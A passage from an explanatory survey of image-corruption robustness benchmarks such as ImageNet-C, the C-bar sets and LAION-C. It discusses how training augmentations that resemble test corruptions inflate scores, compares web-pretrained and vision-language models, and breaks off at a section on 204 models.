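Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the predicted class probabilities for the three images, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when the three predictions agree.

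On CIFAR-10-C, a WideResNet's average error was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% with random chains alone. Mixing the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty lowered it to 11.2%. On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and also lowered its clean error.

The two largest improvements on ImageNet-C were on contrast, where the corruption error fell from 79 to 58, and motion blur, where it fell from 84 to 66. AugMix includes neither corruption, but two of its operations change an image's contrast, and it averages shifted copies of the same picture.

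### Why shifted copies act like motion blur

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) first trained several networks on CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose one type of operation and overlaid random versions of it on each training image. When tested on motion blur, the networks trained with geometric operations did much better than the ordinary network, while those trained with colour operations did no better than it.

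The striped row from earlier (200, 40, 200, 40) shows why. Moving a copy one pixel sideways and averaging it with the original turns every pixel into 120. Motion blur averages pixels along a line, so a two-pixel blur gives exactly the same result. The network has in effect trained on motion blur, although nobody added blur to its training.

### The minimal sample distance

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues needed a distance between image changes. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it makes its final decision, as a description of an image. They describe a change *t* by how far it moves that list on average:

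$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

where *f̂*(*x*) is the list for image *x*. Two changes are similar if they move the network's description in the same direction by the same amount, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces many different changes, so there are several ways to define its distance from a corruption. The obvious one is the distance between the two averages. Mintun and colleagues rejected it after training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network needs only a few relevant examples. They therefore use the closest example instead of the average one:

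$$\text{MSD}=\min_{i}\,\lVert f(t_i)-m\rVert$$

This is the minimal sample distance (MSD), where *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are 100,000 changes drawn at random from the augmentation method, and *m* is the average of *f* over random versions of the corruption. A broad method can have a small MSD to many corruptions.

#### 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 2⁹ = 512 subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they compared each subset's MSD with the error of the network trained with it. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

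| Corruption | Rank correlation between MSD and error |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 |
| Shot noise, defocus blur | 0.83 |
| Zoom blur, elastic | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.69 |
| Fog | 0.68 |
| Frost, contrast | 0.66 |
| Snow | 0.65 |
| Pixelate | 0.35 |
| JPEG | 0.33 |
| Brightness | 0.27 |

The paper suggests that the features describe changes in brightness poorly because overall brightness already varies so much between photographs. Repeating the measurement with a different network gave a correlation of only 0.08 for brightness.

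A correlation across subsets could arise because larger subsets contain more varied changes, which lowers the MSD and may also make networks more robust in general. This is less likely to be the full explanation because including solarise, which creates bright pixels, lowered the MSD to impulse noise but hardly affected the MSD to motion blur, while including sideways shifts did the reverse.

In a more direct experiment, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 AugMix changes, ranked them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small fixed selections. About 100 of the closest changes were enough to beat ordinary AugMix training, which uses around five million different ones. A random selection needed about 1,000 changes to match ordinary AugMix training. Training on the most distant changes lowered accuracy by about 5 points. All the changes came from the same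 method, so their resemblance to the test must account for much of the difference.

### CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar

If a method's gain comes partly from training on images that resemble the test corruptions, the gain should shrink on corruptions that resemble neither the training images nor the original suite. Mintun and colleagues built two test sets, CIFAR-10-C̄ and ImageNet-C̄, to check this.

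They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns found online. From these they made 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions, all about as hard for an ordinary network as the original suite. They measured each candidate's distance from the original corruptions and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they couldn't have picked corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

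- **In both sets:** blue noise sample, brown noise, checkerboard, sparkles and inverse sparkles.
- **Only in CIFAR-10-C-bar:** circular motion blur, lines, pinch and twirl, ripple and transverse chromatic aberration (colour fringes).
- **Only in ImageNet-C-bar:** plasma noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency noise, concentric sine waves and caustic refraction (distortion as if through rippling water).

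#### How much of each gain survived

The table gives average errors (%) with the corruptions applied in memory. The last column is the improvement over the ordinary network on the new set, divided by the improvement on the old set.

| Test images | Training | Original suite | C-bar | Share of gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 80% |
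| CIFAR-10 | AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 33% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| ImageNet | AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| ImageNet | AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| ImageNet | DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| ImageNet | DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |
| ImageNet | ANT, which learns its own noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| ImageNet | Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
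| ImageNet | Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |

The shares for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows are rougher than the others, because those networks came ready-trained with different settings.

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally robust on ImageNet-C (49.3% and 49.2%), but they are more than four points apart on ImageNet-C-bar.

Five networks that owe their robustness mainly to architecture or extra data, including one pretrained on web images, scored between 3.4 points better and 1.1 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new sets aren't simply harder. Two of these networks give a less reassuring comparison than Mintun and colleagues suggest. Noisy Student's training lowered an EfficientNet's error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. About a third of the improvement carried over, which is about the same share as for stylised images.

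#### One corruption that wasn't so different

Even these shares overstate how well some methods do. Blue noise sample resembles impulse noise, except that it adds dark pixels instead of bright ones, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their distance measure may have failed for this corruption. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian cut the error on blue noise sample from 42.9% to 9.0%. Its average error over the other nine corruptions was 25.5%, against 25.4% for the ordinary network, so its entire remaining gain came from blue noise sample. AugMix averaged 16.7% over the same nine, still well below the ordinary network.

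### Similarity or frequency?

Yin and colleagues explain gains and losses in accuracy by spatial frequency, while Mintun and colleagues explain them by how closely the training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Corruptions that look alike usually have similar spectra, so the two explanations often lead to the same prediction. Cases where the predictions differ are more useful for comparing the explanations.

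Resemblance does better on frosted glass blur. The lists that sort corruptions by frequency put it with the other blurs, yet noise training greatly helped Yin and colleagues' network on it and slightly hurt the network on motion blur. By the MSD measure, Patch Gaussian lies close to frosted glass blur, probably because swapping neighbouring pixels looks like noise. Resemblance also makes better sense of why training on fog noise didn't help with fog, since the two look quite different. (Mintun and colleagues didn't measure the MSD between them, so this is only what one would expect.)

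Frequency predicts harm better than MSD does. Noise training made results on contrast 25 points worse. A shift towards broad patterns gives a reason to expect that loss, but a large MSD means only that an augmentation is unlikely to help. The C-bar results show the same trade-off. Patch Gaussian raised the error on brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, from 27.2% to 30.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.5% to 38.9% on ImageNet. Blue noise is mostly high-frequency, so a frequency measure would have predicted the large gain that the MSD did not predict.

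Mintun and colleagues themselves use frequency to explain the results of training on stylised images, which look like none of the corruptions. They suggest that this training mainly alters texture, and so helps most with high-frequency corruptions, which are rarer in ImageNet-C-bar than in ImageNet-C. Neither frequency nor similarity to the training images explains the results on brightness well.

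### Did the gains carry over?

Defenders of these methods can point out that much of the gain survived. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced DeepAugment, stresses that the operations in AugMix and DeepAugment do not overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. It also reports that every tested method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on real blurry photographs.

The first point doesn't rebut Mintun and colleagues' argument that disjoint operations can produce similar images. The second is evidence that the gains aren't an artefact of synthetic corruptions, but it can't separate the two explanations. Overlaid copies resemble blur, so if the gains came from resemblance, AugMix should also help on blurry photographs.

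The gains that remain on C-bar are a better answer to this objection, at least for the broad methods. Mintun and colleagues accept this, and found that training on one kind of change also improves robustness to similar ones and that adding dissimilar operations to a method does little harm. That is a good reason to train on many kinds of change. The size of the gain is still in doubt. Without blue noise sample and checkerboard, AugMix's error on ImageNet-C-bar would have been 54.3%, against 57.4% for the ordinary network, while AutoAugment (57.3%) and Patch Gaussian (57.2%) would have shown almost no gain.

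The original suite also counts some resemblances between training and test several times. For example, training that resembles blur raises the score on all four blur corruptions. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) finds that eight corruptions (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelate) overlap most with the rest of ImageNet-C, so the average reflects robustness to blur more than robustness to brightness.

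### Held-out tests since 2025

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, report both suites side by side. Their method trains partly on AI-generated pictures that a second model has repainted in the style of artworks. Where they add noise, they leave out every type that appears in the test sets. These are accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10, each from the best of three runs:

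| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| Random Erasing, which blanks out rectangles | 95.9 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Random Erasing and noise | 95.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| TrivialAugment, one random operation per image | 96.8 | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 96.8 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| Siedel and colleagues' method, Random Erasing and noise | 96.5 | 92.4 | 86.5 |

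Adding noise to Random Erasing gained 12 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3 on CIFAR-10-C-bar, even though training included none of the test noises. Random Erasing alone gained 1 point on CIFAR-10-C and 8 on the newer CIFAR-10-C-bar. This held-out suite probably resembled the training, because Random Erasing blanks out rectangles and the suite's checkerboard, lines and sparkles also cover parts of the picture.

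The new method beats the last of the older recipes by less than a point on each CIFAR-10 suite. On Tiny ImageNet, it leads that recipe by 8.9 points on the original corruptions and by 5.8 on the new ones, about two-thirds as much.

Some held-out tests are weaker. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) trained small "teacher" networks on the 15 test corruptions, transferred their robustness to "student" networks that saw only clean images, and tested the students on the four validation corruptions. With teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and students on CIFAR-100, accuracy over clean and corrupted images rose by about 4.5 points. But two of these validation corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, closely resemble ones the teachers had trained on, and Mintun and colleagues warn that the validation set is too similar to the test set to serve as a held-out test. It is suitable for tuning but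 can't show that robustness extends to unfamiliar corruptions.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, offer a third explanation that doesn't depend on training resembling the test. They argue that an augmentation helps against all kinds of shift if some of its images stay very close to the originals, because the network then settles on parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment put almost the same share of images near the originals, but AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-C by 0.03 points, while DeepAugment lowered it by 12.7 points.

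Their CIFAR-10-C-bar figures aren't comparable with anyone else's. AugMix's error on these corrupted images is given as 1.7%, well below the 4.9% that *AugMix* reports on clean images for the same architecture, which suggests that something in the set-up differs.

### Checking a claimed gain

Suppose a paper reports that a new training method cuts error on one of these suites by ten points. These checks are ordered from least to most work.

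1. **List what the network trained on.** Write down every operation, including those in the "standard" augmentation, next to the 15 corruptions. Mark identical operations, close relatives (uniform and Gaussian noise) and combinations that imitate a corruption (overlaid shifts and blur). A paper that doesn't list its operations fails at this step.

2. **See where the gain comes from.** Compare the errors corruption by corruption. A gain spread over all four categories is more convincing than one concentrated on the marked corruptions. Then average again without the marked ones.

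3. **Check the comparison.** The baseline needs the same architecture, training length and ordinary augmentation. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) goes further and tests every method under the same set of augmentation recipes, to reduce the risk of over-claiming from a single recipe. If the new method helps with only one recipe, the recipe may deserve the credit.

4. **Run a C-bar suite on both networks.** Compute the surviving share of the gain:

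$$\text{share}=\frac{E^{\text{base}}_{\bar C}-E^{\text{new}}_{\bar C}}{E^{\text{base}}_{C}-E^{\text{new}}_{C}}$$

Here *E* is the average error, *C* the original suite and *C̄* the new one. On ImageNet, AutoAugment, AugMix and DeepAugment kept 58–65% of their original gain, and Patch Gaussian kept 13%. The share means little if the original gain is only a point or two, because chance differences between training runs can be larger than that.

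5. **Look for overlap with C-bar as well.** Repeat the first two steps for its ten corruptions, and recompute the share without blue noise sample. For methods that blank out parts of the image, leave out checkerboard too.

6. **Remove the suspect operation and retrain.** This is the most direct test, and on CIFAR-10 it takes about an hour on one graphics processor for a small network. If the gain on motion blur disappears along with the sideways shifts, the network had in effect trained on motion blur.

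7. **Keep one test unused.** Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set, and point out that a test set of 15 items is tiny. Anyone who tunes a method on C-bar uses it up in the same way. A few corruptions taken from the intended use, such as glare on a particular camera, make a good final test if nobody looks at the results until the method is fixed.

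## Testing models pretrained on web images

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to test classifiers on corruptions absent from their training data, but a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably trained on images with many of them. Readers can compare a paper's listed augmentations with the test corruptions, but they can't check the web images this way because nobody has a full inventory of what those images show.

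### What web images already contain

OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model pretrained on web images. It learned to match 400 million of them with their captions. It classifies a photograph by picking the closest match from a list of descriptions such as "a photo of a frog", with no further training (zero-shot classification). LAION-400M is a public dataset of similar size, also collected from the web.

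Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images for all four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital). *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of vision-language models, assumes that such models were trained on images with JPEG artefacts, because JPEG files are so common.

Models trained on AI-generated images give indirect evidence that exposure to corrupted images during training improves robustness. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.3% on clean images to 44.1% under shot noise, retaining 65% of its clean accuracy. A version trained on generated images fell from 55.1% to 19.9%, retaining 36%. The paper attributes this difference to corruption that is already present in real photographs but not in generated images. Generated images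 also differ from photographs in other ways, so exposure may not explain the whole gap.

Two experiments on other kinds of shift differ on how much CLIP's performance depends on training images that resemble the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images most similar to the test sets, and performance barely fell. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that other pictures in the same style remained. Its CLIP model, trained on 57 million natural images with no drawings or other artistic renditions, did significantly worse on renditions. The equivalent experiment for corruptions would train CLIP on a web collection without its noisy, blurred and foggy pictures.

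Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, disagree with Li and colleagues, saying that noise, blur and weather effects are typically absent from standard training sets. They infer this from the scores of 36 models rather than from looking at the images. As training sets grew, failures on ImageNet-C fell only moderately, while failures on renditions fell steeply. But Li and colleagues' search shows only that damaged pictures exist, not how common they are. Mild blur and JPEG artefacts are probably very common on the web, while noise as heavy as ImageNet-C's severity 5 is probably rare.

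### The six distortions of LAION-C

LAION-C is a test set for models that have already seen ordinary image corruptions in training. Li and colleagues designed six distortions, each at five severity levels, that they thought were too artificial to be common even on the web.

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | tiles 4 pixels wide | tiles 28 pixels wide |
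| Glitched | moves random regions sideways and shifts the colour channels | 4 regions, moved by 8% of the width | 20 regions, moved by 200% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image as short line segments | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on 16-by-16-pixel pieces of other images | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
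| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14-by-14 grid | by 50 | by 150–255 |

(The paper's text describes the mosaic setting as the number of tiles per side, but a table caption calls it the tile size. Only the second reading makes level 5 the hardest.)

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. People can't choose reliably among 1,000 labels, so Li and colleagues merged 285 of the classes into 16 broad ones (ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, car and truck, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, instrument, primate, snake, timekeeping and tool). They removed ambiguous pictures by hand and kept 273 per broad class. The distorted versions of these pictures total 131,040 images. To score a 1,000-class model, they average its probabilities over the original classes within each broad class.

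The levels were set so that, at level 5, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-B) would do no better than chance (6.25%).

### The evidence that LAION-C is less familiar

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, from ResNets trained only on ImageNet to large transformers pretrained on web images. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. Besides the search of LAION-400M, they give two kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is.

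LAION-C is harder than a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, on which the models' scores level off near the top. Scores on LAION-C vary widely, with average accuracy ranging from 19.2% for a DenseNet to 67.5% for EVA-G, a very large transformer.

The other is a feature distance, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A trained network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those lists for two sets of images:

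$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Li and colleagues also report that nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, a larger collection, had a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with about 10% on other out-of-distribution tests. The 27% figure probably includes the drop from level 1 to level 5 as well as differences between models, since even the 16 models in their main results, with averages between 19.2% and 67.5%, could not have a standard deviation above about 24 points.

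The two benchmarks still rank models in much the same order. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both tests.

#### Can anyone solve it?

Li and colleagues checked whether the six distortions destroy all trace of the object, which would make the test useless. They took a large transformer pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with these distortions.

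| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Undistorted images | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The corrupted images therefore keep enough information for a model to classify most of them, although perhaps from cues that people wouldn't use. The experiment also supports the concern about exposure, because training on the exact distortions raised the average score from 57% to 88% with almost no change on clean images. A model trained on a corruption can thus score far higher than an equally capable one that wasn't.

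### Distance and difficulty are not exposure

Li and colleagues computed the FID with a CLIP-trained network, which was trained on web images. If that training made the network insensitive to blur, it gives a blurred frog nearly the same list of numbers as a sharp one, and the distance is small. The distance would also be small if the network were robust to blur without having been trained on it. The FID therefore does not separate familiarity with a corruption from robustness to it, which is the distinction LAION-C is meant to settle. Repeating the measurement with a network trained on other data would help, as would measuring the distance from LAION to undamaged ImageNet photographs. If that baseline were already 35, most of ImageNet-C's distance would not be due to corruption.

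A corruption's difficulty is even weaker evidence that it is rare in web images, because Li and colleagues chose the levels to be difficult. At level 5, for example, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. No model can classify an entirely black picture, however many it has seen. Models can also do well on patterns that are rare on the web, as when a CLIP-pretrained transformer scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard.

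The main argument that LAION-C is an unfamiliar test for these models is that its distortions are strange. I find this convincing for glitched images and vertical lines, but less so for stickers and shapes, because the web has many collages and pictures of partly covered objects.

Whether a model's earlier exposure to similar corruptions is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. If the model will be used in a foggy harbour, it doesn't matter whether it handles fog because it generalises well or because it was trained on a million foggy pictures. ImageNet-C's familiar corruptions are then an advantage, provided that its artificial fog is similar enough to real fog. Testing how a model will handle corruptions that nobody anticipated requires a benchmark like LAION-C.

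### People and models

Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 distorted images, with 2.5 seconds to view each image and then two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, for a total of 11,400 trials. Participants received a bonus for high scores. The table compares their accuracy (%) with that of some of the models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
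|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

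The best models match the best people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. In studies from the 2010s, by contrast, people did far better than networks on noisy images. The average in the "best person" column probably combines the best results of up to six different people, since each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions.

The lead on covered objects may come partly from the background. Li and colleagues suggest that models use what little is visible around the object, such as water near a boat. The models in the table other than GPT-4o had also trained on ImageNet, the source of these photographs, so they could have learned which backgrounds go with which classes. Those associations are useful, but they would not help a model recognize a boat on a trailer.

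People and models also fail on different images. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If each is right half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a κ of 0.3 means 65% agreement. The κ between models and people was mostly 0.15 to 0.45, about the same as for older models.

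People still outperform models in other experiments. Zimmerli and colleagues laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over pictures from ten easily distinguished classes and gave six people unlimited time to classify them. The people's accuracy stayed above 93% at every pattern strength, while the best of five models fell to 87% at the strongest. Only one of the five was a CLIP model trained on web-scale data, and it was small. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared models with 7,718 people on 14 more ordinary corruptions whose strength rose smoothly from none to total. It found a larger gap in people's favour than earlier benchmarks had shown. These results don't support a general claim that models now recognise damaged images better than people do.

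### Where strong models stand on ImageNet-C

The strongest published results come from large vision networks. *DINOv3* lists scores for several of them, each frozen, with a classifier trained on ImageNet added on top.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
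| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 40.0 |

DINOv3's average error on corrupted images is about 15.5% if these scores are mCEs relative to AlexNet, as is usual for ImageNet-C, or 19.6% if they are plain error rates. Its clean error is 11.6%, so corruption raises its error by about four or eight points, compared with about 37 for the original ResNet-50.

The ImageNet-C scores don't look saturated. Clean accuracy varies by less than five points across the table, while the ImageNet-C score, where lower is better, doubles from best to worst. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, but its ImageNet-C score is about 50% higher.

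General-purpose vision-language models did worse on ImageNet-C. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) gave each model the full list of classes and asked it to pick one.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP H (vision model, for comparison) | 84.4 | 67.0 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 62.5 | 81% |
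| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | 55.7 | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 56.1 | 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 40.8 | 65% |
| o4-mini | 55.9 | 37.2 | 67% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5 | 38.9 | 70% |

These figures are for models from 2024 and early 2025, all of which have much stronger successors. They also depend on the procedure, since Ramachandran and colleagues put several images into each request and o4-mini did better with fewer.

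Wrong labels lower these scores too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked the labels of nearly 3,000 ImageNet images, with GPT-4o's answer among the anonymous suggestions. GPT-4o's accuracy on these images rose from about 34% to 55%. The images were unusually hard, so accuracy on all of ImageNet would rise much less. Wrong labels lower both clean and corrupted accuracy, so they probably explain little of the difference between them.

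When a model answers questions about images instead of classifying them, it can also look robust because it barely uses the image. *VLM-RobustBench* therefore measures the damage from corruption relative to how much the uncorrupted image helped the model. InternVL3.5 models do better on that measure than on mCE, while the Qwen models' low mCEs are due in large part to their high accuracy on clean images.

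### Which corruptions still hurt

Web-pretrained models are not all weakest on the same type of corruption. The table gives the accuracy (%) of zero-shot CLIP, from *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), and of a pretrained classifier, from *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024). The models differ, and the corruption severities may too, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

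| ImageNet-C corruptions | Zero-shot CLIP | Pretrained classifier | Same classifier, fine-tuned on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three noises | 13.7 | 51.3 | 40.7 |
| Four blurs | 22.9 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Snow, frost and fog | 33.4 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Brightness | 55.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Contrast | 17.6 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Elastic | 13.6 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Pixelate and JPEG | 33.3 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| All 15 | 25.7 | 54.6 | 52.2 |

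CLIP does much better on JPEG and pixelate than on the three noise corruptions, although Sun and colleagues class all five as high-frequency. Exposure during pretraining would explain this, since the web has far more compressed and shrunken pictures than noisy ones. But JPEG is also a milder corruption, so the pattern is only weak evidence for that explanation. Both models do poorly on contrast, which suggests that the weakness on faint images in earlier, smaller networks persists.

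Noise is also the main problem in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), which tests a method that returns a set of labels that should usually contain the right one. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, SigLIP's sets contained the right label for only 53% of images, and sets across the model families had grown to between 146 and 271 of the 1,000 classes. JPEG compression had a milder effect.

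Some standard classifiers make more errors under blur than under noise. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) counts errors per class at severity 5, using 50 images per class. A ViT-B/16 misclassifies about 61% of images under defocus blur and 48% under Gaussian noise, while ConvNeXt-V2 misclassifies about 72% and 54%. Under heavy contrast loss, 58% of the ViT-B/16's errors within a class are the same wrong label.

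Training data matters as well as architecture. Zimmerli and colleagues compared four CLIP models of the same size (ViT-L/14) over 19 corruption types. Of the images each model classified correctly without corruption, they measured the share it got wrong after corruption.

| Training data | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million images | 10.4% | 25.8% | 51.6% |
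| MetaCLIP, 2.5 billion images | 8.5% | 22.0% | 45.5% |
| DFN, 2 billion filtered images | 6.7% | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| LAION and COYO, 2 billion images (EVA02) | 5.4% | 13.2% | 29.6% |

Training on six times as much data of the same kind helped less than training on a different collection of similar size, though EVA02's training recipe may account for part of its lead. Even the best of the four models loses nearly a third of its correct answers at severity 5.

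Multimodal models differ from people in their sensitivity to frequency, which could affect their results on low-, mid- and high-frequency corruptions. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed eight small open models patches of noise confined to one frequency band and asked whether they could see a pattern. They measured sensitivity by the contrast at which a model answered yes half the time, with a lower contrast meaning higher sensitivity. None of the models matched the human curve. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. The answers also changed with the wording of the question, so part of the result reflects language rather than vision.

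### When ImageNet-C is still informative

ImageNet-C can still measure how well a model trained only on ImageNet handles unseen corruptions, as long as the training augmentations pass the checks for overlap with the test corruptions. Scores also differ between small and large models. In *NEO* (2025), a small vision transformer scored 22.9% on frosted glass blur and 32.5% on zoom blur, while a large one scored 44.8% and 55.0%.

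These benchmarks also suit research on test-time adaptation, which compares the same model with and without adaptation, so earlier exposure is the same in both. NEO, which re-centres a model's internal features without training, raised the small transformer's accuracy on frosted glass blur by 3.1 points and the large one's by 1.6. The gains for CLIP are smaller. The prototype-based method raised its average accuracy from 25.7% to 26.3%, and a rival method, TDA, gained almost nothing overall because it raised accuracy on pixelate by 5.8 points but lowered it on Gaussian noise by 3.4.

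Anyone who fine-tunes a pretrained model should run ImageNet-C again afterwards. The classifier in the table above lost about 11 points on noise after fine-tuning on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, but its average over all 15 corruptions fell by only 2.4 points. Training only a new final layer left the average unchanged.

CIFAR-10-C is harder to interpret for these models. In *Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026), a small DINOv3 network scored 41.3% under Gaussian noise at severity 2 and 26.0% at severity 3, and a CLIP model scored 59.5% and 45.8%. These models normally take images at least 224 pixels wide, so testers have to enlarge the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images about seven times, which turns pixel-level noise into coarse blotches. A low score may therefore reflect the model's unfamiliarity with such blotches more than weakness against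 fine noise.

LAION-C will also become more familiar to models over time. Li and colleagues ask people not to train on it, but *Back to Source* (2026) already uses its distortions to test methods that adapt to the test images. That study regenerated the mosaic and sticker images from a pool of 5,000 source pictures instead of all 50,000 validation images. The smaller pool gives the mosaic fewer colours to choose from, so the study's mosaic scores may not match those on the published files.

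## Judging whether the scores predict real-world robustness

A high score on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C is useful for choosing a classifier only if the model also performs well on photographs taken in poor conditions. Since 2020, researchers have checked this by testing the same models on synthetically corrupted images and on unaltered photographs. Their conclusions depend on which real-world changes they test and whether they correct for clean accuracy.

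### 204 models on synthetic and natural test sets

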